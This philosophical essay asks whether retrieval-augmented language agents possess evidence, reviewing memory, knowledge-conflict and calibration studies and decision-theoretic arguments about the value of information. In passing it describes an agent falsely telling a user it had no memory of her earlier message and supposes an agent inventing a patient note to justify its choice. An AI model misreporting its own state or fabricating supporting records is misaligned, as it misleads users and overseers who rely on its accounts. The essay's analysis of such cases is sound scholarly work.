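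If evidence requires consciousness, a doctor could read every note in the clinic's store, trace how each one affected the agent's advice, and still be unable to find out whether the agent had any evidence about Lin. If evidence requires only the right inner states, she could in principle find out by examining the system. That makes the second view far more useful for judging agents, but it isn't a reason to think it is true. It can be just as hard to find out whether an animal is in pain, and that difficulty doesn't show that pain must be something easier to detect.

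## What experiments show about the use of retrieved documents

Experiments can't tell us whether evidence requires consciousness, but they can test what retrieved text does to an agent. Several of the philosophical accounts depend on the answers to these questions:

- Does retrieved text change what the agent says? Representationalists and functionalists count a stored sentence as a belief only if it can affect the agent in the right way.
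- Does the agent respond more strongly to reliable text than to unreliable text? Shanahan says that a believer must be able to update appropriately on evidence.
- Does the change carry over to action? Dispositionalists explain belief mainly by what an agent is disposed to do.

Researchers also have to distinguish whether a document was retrieved from whether the model used it. If the clinic agent doesn't follow the nurse's note about Lin, the doctor can't tell from the mistake alone whether the program never found the note or the model received it and chose another drug anyway.

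### Failures to find and failures to use

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long two-person conversations. They stored the conversations in three forms (raw chunks, extracted facts and summaries) and tried three search methods with each, always retrieving five items. They compared the model's answers with and without the retrieved items, as we might delete Lin's note to see whether the choice of drug changes.

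With raw chunks and the best search method, the retrieved items improved 79.0% of the answers. Across all nine combinations, the model got 11.4% to 46.3% of questions wrong because retrieval didn't supply enough information. It received something relevant but still answered wrongly on 3.9% to 8.1% of questions, and it contradicted its own retrieved memories on another 0.4% to 1.4%.

These are percentages of all questions, so a bad search makes failures of uptake look rarer, because the model has fewer relevant items to misuse. Suppose that every correct answer had a relevant item behind it. With raw chunks and the best search, the model then failed to make good use of relevant items on

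$$\frac{6.2+1.2}{81.1+6.2+1.2}\approx 8.4\%$$

of the questions for which it had them. With extracted facts and a keyword search, which had the most retrieval failures, the figure is about 8.2%. So uptake was about equally reliable in the two systems, although one of them found relevant items far more often.

The study used one model and one set of questions, and relied on language models to judge the answers. It also counted cases where the store had lost the necessary detail as retrieval failures. *EvalMem* (2026) distinguishes failures to store a fact, to retrieve it and to use it. Retrieval was the most common point of failure in every setting, across seven memory systems and three datasets.

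*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In its tests of three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the program had retrieved the relevant memory. The two studies used different tasks, which probably explains much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues mostly asked what somebody had said, so a model that found the right passage could repeat it. *MemSyco-Bench* also asks models to judge facts when a memory conflicts with other evidence, or to choose which of several memories is still valid. A model can fail at these tasks by trusting a memory too much, so the retrieved memory influenced at least some of these errors.

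*Mem2ActBench* (2026) tests whether agents can use what they remember to fill in the details of a tool call, such as a user's preferred setting. As memory systems improved, the share of errors in which the agent retrieved the evidence but didn't use it rose substantially, though missed retrievals were still the largest category of error even in strong systems.

Models often answer incorrectly even when given the right document. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents that change over time. Without any document, GPT-5 had the best average score, 35.4%. Supplying the correct document fixed 37.0% of the items, but about a third stayed wrong, and 5.5% went from right to wrong. Some models may have missed the decisive passage, while others may have found it but misunderstood which version was in force. Researchers could distinguish these errors by moving the passage to different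 places in a long input and keeping everything else the same. If the answer changed with the position, the model was probably missing the passage in some positions.

Overlooked passages matter most for the narrow view, because they are in the context window but may not be active in the agent's reasoning. Experiments can measure how often agents overlook passages, but those measurements can't settle whether the narrow view should count such passages as evidence the agent has.

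### Documents that contradict the weights

In the Mill Street pharmacy case, the agent's weights favour one answer and its saved note gives another. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) measured which source determines a model's answer in such conflicts, using 450 questions on topics such as who directed a film. In the simplest test, a sentence just before the question stated a false answer as fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

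The models gave the false answer less often when they had already answered the question themselves and then read that a new source disagreed. Claude gave it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. All five models in the study kept their own answers more often when the subject was popular on Wikipedia. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, adopted the false answer for 84.6% of the least popular third of subjects but 53.8% of the most popular third.

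This partly supports the view that models respond to reasons. If a model has seen a fact thousands of times in training, a single sentence contradicting that fact should be less likely to change its answer than it would be for an obscure fact. But in the simplest test, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the sentence about equally often for famous and obscure subjects, which is hard to justify if their answers express their beliefs.

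A model that repeats a false answer from a document may not believe it. A person asked "The director is David Nutter. Who is the director?" might say "David Nutter" because the questioner seems to want that answer. In a further test, Jeripity Venkata told models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge. They followed the document almost every time under the first instruction, but only 6% to 71% of the time under the second, depending on the model. Evidently, at least some of them could still produce their original answer and had repeated the false one because the task seemed to call for it.

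Cappelen and Dever's rough model, on which ChatGPT believes what it is inclined to say, has trouble with this result. If we apply it to each prompt separately, it implies that the language model changes its mind about who directed the film whenever someone changes the instruction. They could reply that only some answers are sincere, just as a student might explain a theory in an exam even though she rejects it. But then they need something besides the answers themselves to tell which ones are sincere.

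A single independent researcher ran the study, using questions from the existing PopQA question set. The false answers were sometimes implausible, and the researcher notes that their plausibility affects the results. Some questions were about subjects so obscure that the models may not have learned an answer that the text could override. However, Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, says that models often ignore a supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training. Jeripity Venkata attributes part of the disagreement between studies to differences in the texts they used. In one earlier study, which swapped a name inside an existing passage, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In another, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage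 about 96% of the time.

*Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicting texts harmed performance substantially on tasks that need a lot of background knowledge, but only a little on tasks that need hardly any. It also warns that a language model used as a judge may score answers higher when they match its own weights, which is a problem for the many studies that use such judges.

These results suggest that a recent model would usually follow a clear note about the pharmacy's Sunday hours once the note was in its context window. The agent as a whole is less reliable, because the program also has to find the note. If the program found the note for 85% of questions and the model followed it 98% of the time, the agent would use the note in about $0.85\times 0.98\approx 83\%$ of its answers. A dispositionalist could reasonably say that this agent believes the pharmacy is closed on Sundays, though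 it is a less clear case of belief than a person who hardly ever forgets.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to whether the model relies on the supplied text or on its weights. They could push the model towards either source by shifting the activity along this direction. A direction they found using simple factual conflicts also worked on tasks involving retrieved documents, stored memories and rules.

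This supports the representationalist view that an agent can have both a note that the pharmacy is closed and an internal state representing it as open. A separate setting could determine which of the two guides the answer. But Lou and colleagues describe the direction as a general preference for external knowledge. If so, shifting it makes a model rely more on both a careful nurse's note and a careless one, which isn't the same as judging how good either note is.

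### Confidence and the quality of evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested that judgment more directly in *From Evidence to Belief*. They take their standard from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree. On this view, evidence for a hypothesis should raise your confidence in it, evidence against should lower it, and irrelevant information should leave it unchanged. Stronger supporting evidence should raise it more than weaker evidence does.

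In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were given questions along with texts of varying quality, and were asked for an answer and a confidence level. One question asked which organelles animal cells use to turn food into energy. A good text said mitochondria, a conflicting text said chloroplasts, and a "coincidental" text gave the right answer by luck, for example because something had made the writer think of mitochondria. The table gives average confidence and accuracy on a set of science questions.

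| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct explanation | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the correct explanation | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Correct explanation with false sentences added | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Conflicting explanation | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
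| Right answer reached by luck | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Explanation for a different question | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Both models passed the easiest test, becoming more confident and more accurate when given a correct explanation. When given conflicting text, only GPT-4o's confidence fell by a statistically significant amount. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't consistently lower their confidence when they see contrary evidence.

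I don't think the figures support this conclusion, because they measure confidence in whatever answer the model gives, and that answer can change. Suppose a model is 90% confident in "mitochondria", reads the conflicting text, and switches to "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. Its reported confidence has fallen by only 10 points, but its confidence in "mitochondria" has fallen from 90% to at most 20%, which is a large response to contrary evidence. To test the Bayesian rule, the researchers would have to measure confidence in the same answer before and after the model reads the text.

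The results for lucky explanations are similarly ambiguous. Kim and colleagues say that models handle these explanations badly, because a model often takes the right answer from a text that gives no good reason for it. But GPT-4o was less confident after reading a lucky explanation (90.2%) than after a correct one (98.6%), so it responded to the difference. Their two other measures of confidence support the criticism better, because they rose slightly with lucky explanations.

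The result for irrelevant text is clearer. An explanation for a different question cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 53%, even though it contained no information about the right answer. When the text came from a different kind of question, such as a maths problem, accuracy was closer to its level with no text. The model may have treated text on a similar subject as if it had been provided to help.

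This matters for views that tie possession of evidence to uptake. The irrelevant text clearly influenced the model but gave it no reason to change its answer. Influence may be necessary for an agent to have a text as evidence, but it can't be sufficient. If a billing record nudged the clinic agent towards penicillin, it would be a cause of the agent's choice but not evidence about Lin's allergy.

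Kim and colleagues also varied the quality of evidence that contained the right answer. Both models reported higher confidence when the evidence came from a reputable source, was more detailed or recent, or described a controlled experiment. But the more reputable and detailed texts sometimes lowered accuracy. Confidence measured by the probability a model assigned to its answer tokens didn't consistently rise with the quality of the evidence. This fits Kwon's results with hearsay.

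Kim and colleagues suggest that language models lack justified beliefs by Bayesian standards, but say their results don't settle whether models have beliefs or knowledge. They didn't test people for comparison, and both models they tested are now old. Meeting Shanahan's requirement takes some ability to update appropriately, which these models had. If only an ideal Bayesian has beliefs, the results count against these models having them, but that stricter standard would also exclude most people.

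### Reasoning from search results

Search agents collect their own documents, so researchers can also ask whether the agents have good reasons to search and to stop. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a test that examines each step an agent takes. Experts annotated 190 records of agents at work, with more than 1,800 steps in total. GPT-4.1-mini, which agreed with the experts fairly well, then annotated another 28,493 records.

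All the agents used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. One was the ordinary model, another had a few worked examples in its prompt, and developers had trained four others to search, rewarding them for good results.

Shao and colleagues call a reasoning step grounded if the retrieved text supports every factual claim in it. Even the best agent, which was given worked examples, grounded only 27% of its steps on average. The trained agents gave better final answers than the ordinary model but didn't reason from evidence as well as the agent with examples.

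The 27% figure is less bad than it sounds because the annotation rules also count steps that make no factual claim, like "I should look for the winner", as ungrounded. This probably explains part of why planning steps scored below 20% for every agent. Steps that drew conclusions from search results scored much higher, at 56% for the agent ASearcher and 63% for Search-R1.

The researchers also checked whether agents waited for good evidence before answering. The ordinary model answered without finding clear and sufficient evidence in 63.1% of cases, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. When the trained agents had such evidence, 31.6% of their answers were correct, compared with 8.4% when they had none. The 31.6% figure may be low partly because the annotator judged each result by the search that produced it. A page that fully answered "Who directed this film?" would count as good evidence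 even if the user had asked where the director was born.

Training therefore seems to have improved the agent's decision about when to answer more than the reasoning before it. This counts against treating responsiveness to evidence as a single skill. An agent could be disposed to wait for evidence, as a believer should, while its written reasoning often failed to mention what it had found. But that reasoning may leave out evidence that affected the answer, so an ungrounded step doesn't prove that the agent ignored the documents.

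An agent called ReSearch had to find out who won the first series of *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a text saying that the comedian Jack Dee had won, but then wrote that it still had to find the winner and kept searching. It eventually gave the right answer. If having evidence requires only that the text be in the context window, the agent had conclusive evidence as soon as it retrieved the text. If the evidence must be active in its reasoning, the agent seems to have acquired it later, perhaps without receiving any new information.

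### From evidence to action

An agent can also describe its evidence sensibly and then act as though the evidence were much better. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to advise a client on questions that nobody could reliably answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could give a forecast, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment.

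The models committed 6.5% of the time when given only the question, 14.8% when given two past prices, and 54.0% when given a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The rate fell to 3.5% when the panel was for a different company, so the models weren't simply reacting to the presence of numbers.

In another experiment, Aggarwal replaced the figures with plausible false ones. The models committed 24.5% of the time with a short panel, 37.6% with a fuller, accurate one, 38.3% when six of the fuller panel's indicators came from the wrong date, and 36.8% when all its figures were wrong. Aggarwal calls the short panel "no panel", but it included prices and two indicators, so the models had less market data in that condition rather than none.

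The effect on the averages came almost entirely from one company's models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed 4.2% of the time with the short panel, 62.5% with the accurate one and 70.8% with the partly false one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also committed more often with the fuller panels. Three other models nearly always committed in these three conditions and four never did, though one of those four often gave unreadable answers.

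The models had no way to tell the false figures from the true ones, so it is not damning that both worked equally well. An internalist would say that the two panels gave a model the same evidence, so it should respond to them the same way. A supporter of E=K can say that only the accurate panel gave the model knowledge of the market, and that the false one deceived it. Neither view predicts that a deceived model will behave differently, so the experiment doesn't help decide between them.

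The models' real mistake was to treat even an accurate panel as a good reason to make a forecast. They had evidence about past prices, but it supported little about future ones. An account of what it takes to possess evidence can't explain this mistake, because an agent can possess evidence and still misjudge what it supports.

Aggarwal concludes that the models' actions changed while their beliefs barely did. Between the bare question and the full panel, their average stated probability moved from 4.7 to 7.7 points away from 50%, while commitment rose by 47.5 points. But this contrast depends on what counts as acting. Most of the forecasts were close to 50%, and if we count only those at least 15 points away, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. A model that tells a client there is a 53% chance of a rise has arguably said what it believes, even if declining would have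 been more helpful.

The best evidence of a gap comes from asking the models to judge first whether the outcome was predictable. With the full panel, they said it wasn't 90% of the time. Counting the bare questions too, they committed to a prediction in only 0.4% of the cases they had judged unpredictable. They could evidently recognise that the panel didn't help, but often didn't do so unless instructed to.

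*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found a similar gap with conflicting memories. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three other models were better at noticing and explaining a conflict than at acting sensibly on it, for instance by asking the user a question or choosing an easily reversed option. If the clinic agent had two conflicting notes about Lin, it might point out the conflict and still prescribe penicillin.

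For a dispositionalist, such an agent is a mixed case, because it talks as if it believes Lin's allergy status is uncertain but acts as if it believes penicillin is safe. Representationalists can more easily say that it believes the status is uncertain and fails to act on that belief, provided the belief would guide its choice in other circumstances. Researchers could check whether it would by changing the instructions, as Aggarwal did.

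### Ignoring evidence and lacking it

Language agents could make these mistakes and still have evidence. People also misuse evidence they have, as Alfred does when he believes a well-supported proposition because he likes the sound of it.

An experiment in SeekBench separates poor evidence from poor use of it. Shao and colleagues gave an agent the documents and reasoning from another agent's search and asked it to write the answer without searching further. The ordinary model had retrieved text that supported better answers than the ones it gave. When four of the trained agents answered from its records, they scored on average 2.4 points higher than it had, on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with the correct answer. With Search-R1, the gain was 3.5 points.

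This shows that the evidence was available in the records, but not that the ordinary model possessed it. If a child and a doctor look at the same X-ray, we might say that only the doctor has evidence of a fracture. On Lord's account, for example, the model has a fact as a reason only if it is disposed to treat that fact as a reason. If the model couldn't have used the text under any instruction, it would be more like the child.

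A better test is whether the *same* agent can use the information after a small change that adds nothing to its evidence. When Aggarwal instructed models to consider first whether a question was answerable, commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6%. The first instruction contained no information about the market, so it seems to have helped the models use an understanding of the question they already had.

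One user's account from August 2026 illustrates how little a single failure shows. The user runs an agent with an external store and keeps a record of its inputs. She told it that she had completed a course, which she had also mentioned six days earlier. The agent replied that it hadn't known and had no memory of previous conversations, although her earlier message was in its context window. About twenty hours later, it brought up its retrieved memories without being asked. A keyword search of 88 inputs with stored memories found only this denial, but could have missed others.

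The agent may have overlooked the message in a long input, repeated a stock phrase about having no memory, or not counted reading text from a database as remembering. Only the first explanation gives much reason to think it lacked the evidence in the narrow sense. In the other two cases, it could have had her message as evidence that she had finished the course and still have been wrong, or spoken loosely, about its own memory.

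The clinic could run a similar check after the agent passes over Lin's note and chooses another antibiotic. With the same text in the context window, a doctor could ask whether Lin has ever taken penicillin. If the agent answers from the note, it was able to use the information all along, and on McCain's view it probably had the note as evidence when it chose. A defender of the narrow view can reply that the question made the note active for the first time. If the agent still says there is no record, however the doctor asks, the case that it has the note as evidence is much weaker, even though the whole note is in the context window.

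## How possession changes choices and the value of searching

Penicillin may be the best drug for Lin if the clinic agent has the nurse's note as evidence, but it may be reckless if the agent doesn't. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, can make this difference exact and measure the value of looking for the note.

An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that this theory can assess choices that are neither conscious nor voluntary, including those of a computer or an algorithm. The calculations below therefore don't depend on whether language agents have experiences.

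They do depend on what evidence the agent has. Bayesians hold that an agent should change its degrees of belief by conditioning on its evidence. If $e$ is everything the agent has learned, its new probability for a hypothesis $h$ is its old probability for $h$ given $e$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(h)=P_{\text{old}}(h\mid e)$$

The formula doesn't specify what belongs in $e$. Some Bayesians think an agent's new evidence is whatever it has just become certain of. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, argues that this answer ignores important differences. He imagines a detective who is unsure whether a glove belongs to a suspect and whether the suspect is the murderer. She might become certain that the glove is his, which makes her nearly certain of his guilt. Or she might become convinced of his guilt, which makes her certain that the glove is his. Her probabilities could start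 and end the same in both cases, but she has responded to evidence only in the first.

In Dunn's other example, Tom and Pete walk out of an air-conditioned building in New York. Tom becomes certain that New York is hot, Pete becomes certain that Sydney is hot, and each adjusts the rest of his beliefs to match. Both follow the formula, but only Tom seems to have evidence for his new belief.

A language agent could make the detective's mistake by deciding that Lin tolerates penicillin and then inventing a note to support the decision. It could then have the same probabilities as an agent that had read a real note. Dunn's own account, which explains having evidence in terms of reliability, would presumably exclude the invented note, since making up notes isn't a reliable way to learn about patients.

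### The price of a check

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that Lin is allergic to penicillin. Giving her penicillin is worth 10 if she isn't allergic and −100 if she is. Another antibiotic works less well but is safe, so it is worth 6 either way. The expected utility of penicillin is

$$0.9\times 10+0.1\times(-100)=-1$$

The agent should therefore choose the alternative. Penicillin is the better choice only if the chance of an allergy is below 4 in 110, or about 3.6%.

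Now suppose the agent can first run a check that settles whether she is allergic. There is a 0.9 chance that she is not, in which case the agent will choose penicillin, and a 0.1 chance that she is, in which case it will choose the alternative. The expected utility of checking and then choosing is $0.9\times 10+0.1\times 6=9.6$. The value of information is the improvement over choosing now, $9.6-6=3.6$. The check is worth running if the money, delay and computing it requires reduce utility by less than 3.6 in total.

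All of this value comes from the cases in which Lin is not allergic. The check doesn't protect her from a reaction, because without it the agent would have given her the safe drug anyway.

A search of Lin's record is worth less because a note can be wrong. On the figures used earlier, the chance that her record contains a note reporting no reaction is 0.5 if she tolerates penicillin and 0.02 if she doesn't. If the agent finds the note, it should choose penicillin, and if not, it should stay with the alternative. The value of the search is

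$$0.9\times 0.5\times(10-6)-0.1\times 0.02\times(100+6)\approx 1.6$$

If the agent can't tell her record from an imitation on a web page, the 0.02 becomes 0.05 and the search is worth only about 1.3. A program that labels the sources of retrieved text can therefore make the same search more valuable.

### Paying to read a stored note

Suppose the store already contains a note that conclusively shows Lin isn't allergic, but the program hasn't retrieved it. On the narrow view, the agent doesn't have this evidence, so the chance of an allergy is still 0.1, and retrieving a conclusive note is worth 3.6, the same as the check.

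On the wide view, which counts everything an agent has stored as its evidence, the chance of an allergy given that evidence is already zero, so penicillin is worth 10. Retrieving the note is worth nothing because the note is already part of the evidence. Yet the agent can't act on the note until the program copies it into the context window. Suppose retrieval reduces the value of the outcome by 1. If the agent skips retrieval as worthless, it will choose the alternative and get 6, whereas if it retrieves the note, it will get 9.

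A defender of the wide view can say that the agent ought to choose penicillin even without retrieving the note. Dunn's view of Bayesian theories offers some support, since he treats them as standards for evaluating beliefs, not as procedures a thinker could follow. A doctor reviewing the case could then say that penicillin was the best choice given everything on file, even though the agent couldn't have known this at the time. But a standard that treats the note as already in use doesn't help the clinic decide whether to pay for retrieval.

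A better reply is that retrieval can be valuable without adding to the agent's evidence. On Pettigrew's account, the value of gathering evidence depends on which options the agent would choose given its degrees of belief before and after gathering it. He extends this to evidence that is in storage but hasn't yet reached whatever part of the mind revises those degrees of belief. Deciding whether to attend to such evidence is then like deciding whether to gather it. Someone who knew what Lin's note said would value its retrieval at 4, the difference between penicillin and the alternative. The agent doesn't know what it will find, so it should value the retrieval at 3.6.

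This makes the wide view compatible with sensible searching, but it also means that possessing the note in the wide sense doesn't affect the decision. The agent would make the same calculation if the note were on a website that nobody had ever visited.

The moderate view has a similar problem when the model has to request each search. The agent may skip a search that would have found the note. Under this view, the note could still count as the agent's evidence, even though the agent chose a drug without considering it.

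### When a search finds nothing

Searches often return nothing, and the significance of an empty result depends on how complete the source is. Suppose a regional index lists 60% of patients' penicillin allergies and never lists one by mistake. Out of 1,000 patients like Lin, 100 are allergic. The index lists 60 of them, so a search finds nothing for the other 940 patients, 40 of whom are allergic. If the search finds nothing for Lin, the chance that she is allergic is

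$$\frac{0.1\times 0.4}{0.1\times 0.4+0.9}\approx 4.3\%$$

The risk has fallen by more than half, but penicillin is still worth only about 5.3, so the agent should choose the alternative. It should also choose the alternative if the index lists an allergy. The search can't change the choice of drug, so it has no value for this decision. An empty result would make penicillin the better choice only if the index listed more than about 66% of allergies.

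Two such searches can be worth running together even though each is worth nothing alone. Suppose a second index lists 60% of the allergies the first misses. Of the 1,000 patients, 916 would be in neither index, and only 16 of those would be allergic. After two empty results, the chance of an allergy would be 1.7% and penicillin would be worth about 8.1. Before costs, the pair is worth about 1.9.

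An agent that judged each search only by its immediate effect on the choice would never start searching. Pettigrew says that, as with a course of dental treatment, it can be rational to begin an inquiry whose early steps bring no improvement, or even make things worse temporarily, provided you are likely to finish it. The benefit here also depends on the second index being at least partly independent of the first.

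An agent learns from an empty search only that this search returned nothing. If the program leaves the context window unchanged after an unsuccessful search, the model may be unable to detect even that a search took place. The program should report the empty result, and the model also needs information about how complete the index is. An agent that treated every empty result as proof of tolerance would give penicillin to all 940 patients, 40 of whom would have a reaction.

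### Good's theorem

Apart from the resources they used, none of these searches made the agent's prospects worse. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true in general under certain assumptions. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Janina Hosiasson anticipated the result in 1931, and Frank Ramsey did so in an unpublished note.

Suppose an agent can choose an option $a$ now, or first learn at no cost which of several propositions $e$ is true. Good showed that

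$$\sum_{e}P(e)\,\max_a EU(a\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_a EU(a)$$

The left side is the expected utility of learning first and then choosing the best option, and the right side is the expected utility of the best option now. Learning first is strictly better if there is some chance it will reveal that another option is better than the agent's original choice.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximise people's total income could impose one tax system on the whole United States or choose the best system for each state. Choosing state by state must do at least as well overall, because it does at least as well in every state. Similarly, an agent that can choose a drug for each possible search result does at least as well as one that must choose the same drug for all of them.

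The theorem is about expectations, so it doesn't guarantee a better outcome. A true note that Lin once took penicillin safely could lead the agent to give it to her after she has become allergic. The theorem also relies on several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility and conditions on what it learns.
- Looking is free and has no effect on how well the options will turn out.
- Whatever the agent learns is true.
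- The propositions it might learn form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true in each possible situation.

An agent that reads a doubtful note may become more confident of something without becoming certain of anything. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to this kind of learning.

The assumption about expected utility excludes some attitudes to risk that many people find reasonable. Ahmed and Salow discuss a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people prefer a ticket that pays $5 million if the number is from 2 to 11 over one that pays $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. If both tickets also paid $1 million for numbers from 12 to 100, most would prefer the second, which would then be certain to pay $1 million.

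Suppose these people can first find out whether the number is above 11. If it isn't, the extra prize makes no difference, so they should choose the same way in both cases. So in at least one case, the information could make them willing to take a ticket they now reject. Someone who thinks this attitude to risk is rational must accept that it can be rational to avoid free information.

### Two documents, at most one of them forged

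Externalism about evidence puts pressure on the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. Suppose an agent is about to read two documents. Either both are genuine, only the first is a forgery, or only the second is a forgery, and these possibilities are equally likely. Afterwards, someone will offer the agent a bet that gains 3 if both documents are genuine and loses 2 otherwise. Before it reads them, the expected value of the bet is

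$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3+\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-2)=-\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The agent should decline. Now suppose that when it reads a genuine document, it knows that the document is genuine. When it reads a forgery, it doesn't know this, but it also can't tell that it doesn't know. On E=K, the thesis that an agent's evidence is exactly what it knows, reading the documents has these effects:

| What is true | What the agent's evidence leaves open | Probability that both are genuine | Expected value of the bet after reading | Actual result of accepting |
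|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are genuine | Both are genuine | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first is a forgery | Both are genuine, or only the first is a forgery | 1/2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Only the second is a forgery | Both are genuine, or only the second is a forgery | 1/2 | 0.5 | −2 |

The agent accepts the bet in every case. It can work this out beforehand, so it should expect to lose 1/3 on average if it reads the documents and nothing if it doesn't. It should therefore be willing to pay a little to leave them unread. Pettigrew gives an example with the same payoffs, in which vague answers about the colour of a handkerchief always raise the probability that it is teal from 1/3 to 1/2.

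An internalist who holds that the three situations are the same from the inside will say that reading gives the agent the same evidence in each. On this view, the probability that both documents are genuine stays at 1/3, so the agent declines the bet. On the externalist view, the agent has more evidence, all of it true, and does worse because of it.

Reading these documents is harmful only when the possible gain is larger than the possible loss but less than twice as large. If the possible loss were 4 instead of 2, for example, the agent would accept only when it knew that both documents were genuine, and reading them would be worth 1.

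Externalism also causes no trouble when there is only one document. If the document is genuine, the agent learns this, and if it is a forgery, the agent's probabilities stay the same. Pettigrew uses a result by the economist John Geanakoplos to explain why such cases are harmless. Free evidence is never bad in expectation if it meets three conditions: it is always true, an agent that has the evidence also has evidence of having it, and whenever two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one includes the other. The two-document case violates only the last condition. The agent's evidence when the first document is a forgery is compatible with its evidence when the second is a forgery, because both allow that the two documents are genuine, but neither body of evidence includes the other.

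### Responses to the failure

One could deny that an agent could be in this situation. The agent knows in advance that reading the documents will make it more confident that both are genuine, whatever the truth is, so it could read them just to convince itself. In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that such intentionally biased inquiry is impossible. For example, you can't look into whether you are popular in a way that you expect mostly to give you evidence that you are. He takes this to support an access principle, on which agents can tell what their own evidence is. If so, an agent with a forged document could tell that its evidence didn't show the document to be genuine.

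In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow accepts that agents sometimes lack this access, but argues that rational agents can't suspect that they themselves lack it. The agent with two documents knows in advance that it will lack this access if either document is a forgery. So on this view too, a rational agent apparently couldn't be in the situation described.

Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem is less trivial than it appears, because it depends on a disputed claim about observation. Their example is a clock with 60 unmarked positions and one hand. If the hand is at 53, looking tells you only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and you can't tell that this is exactly what you have learned. You can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even" for 60 cents each, and each pays $1 if it wins. Before you look, you should buy neither. But if you look when the hand is at an odd number, two of the three remaining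 positions are even, so you will bet on "even" and lose. The same happens in reverse when the hand is at an even number. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle whether such situations are possible.

One objection is that you can't base a choice on probabilities unless you know what they are. Ahmed and Salow reply with an old story about a dog tracking its prey to a place where three paths meet. The dog smells no trace of the prey on two of them and runs down the third. It acts rationally on its belief about where the prey is, even though it doesn't know it has that belief. This reply suits language agents because a document can influence a model's choice whether or not the model can report that influence.

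Ahmed and Salow replace Good's theorem with a principle they call Conditionality: a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can freely do so. The agent needn't learn the answer. For example, someone could program a computer to bet according to a fact only the computer can detect. Similarly, the program at Lin's clinic could block a penicillin order whenever a complete and accurate database lists an allergy, and allow it otherwise. The choice of drug would then depend on her allergy status as it should, and the clinic would gain the full 3.6, even if the database entry never appeared in the model's context window.

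According to Kevin Dorst and colleagues, whose work Pettigrew describes, free information is worth having for every decision if and only if you have what they call Total Trust in your later self. This means that, for any uncertain quantity, if you learn only that your later self will expect it to be at least a certain amount, you should now expect it to be at least that amount too.

The agent with two documents fails the test. After reading, it will expect the bet to be worth at least 0.5. Since this is true in all three possibilities, the agent learns nothing from this fact and still expects to lose 1/3.

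Das (2023) argues in *The Value of Biased Information* that three attractive claims conflict: it is always rational to gather and use free evidence, evidence can include facts about the external world, and rational agents update by conditioning. He casts doubt on the first. His handout *Externalism and value of information* notes that some philosophers accept externalism about evidence, the second claim, to avoid scepticism about the external world, so giving it up would also have a drawback.

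Miriam Schoenfield's work suggests a change to the third claim. She shows that the plan with the highest expected utility is to condition on the fact that you received your evidence, which can be more informative than the evidence itself. If the first document is a forgery, the agent's evidence is compatible with both being genuine. But the agent would have received different evidence if both were genuine, so the fact that it received this evidence rules that out. An agent that followed Schoenfield's plan would accept the bet only when both documents were genuine, and reading them would be worth 1.

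However, the agent may be unable to follow the plan because, by assumption, it can't tell what evidence it has. An externalist can reply that ordinary conditioning has the same problem, since it also requires agents to respond to evidence they may not recognise. Dmitri Gallow agrees with Salow that rational updating should never be guaranteed to make an agent more confident of a falsehood, but he proposes a different updating rule instead of giving up externalism.

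Pettigrew accepts both the example and ordinary conditioning. He thinks the agent's mistake would be to look, given the bet it will face. This seems right as advice, but it implies that an agent could respond perfectly to true evidence and still wish it had less.

How much of this matters for real language agents depends on what they treat as evidence. Pettigrew shows that evidence can look biased when it isn't. Suppose you ask what is in the fridge and know that the answer will be either "lettuce or cabbage" or "cabbage or radishes". Either answer seems to make cabbage more likely. But you also learn which answer you got, and you can get only one, so your possible evidence forms a partition.

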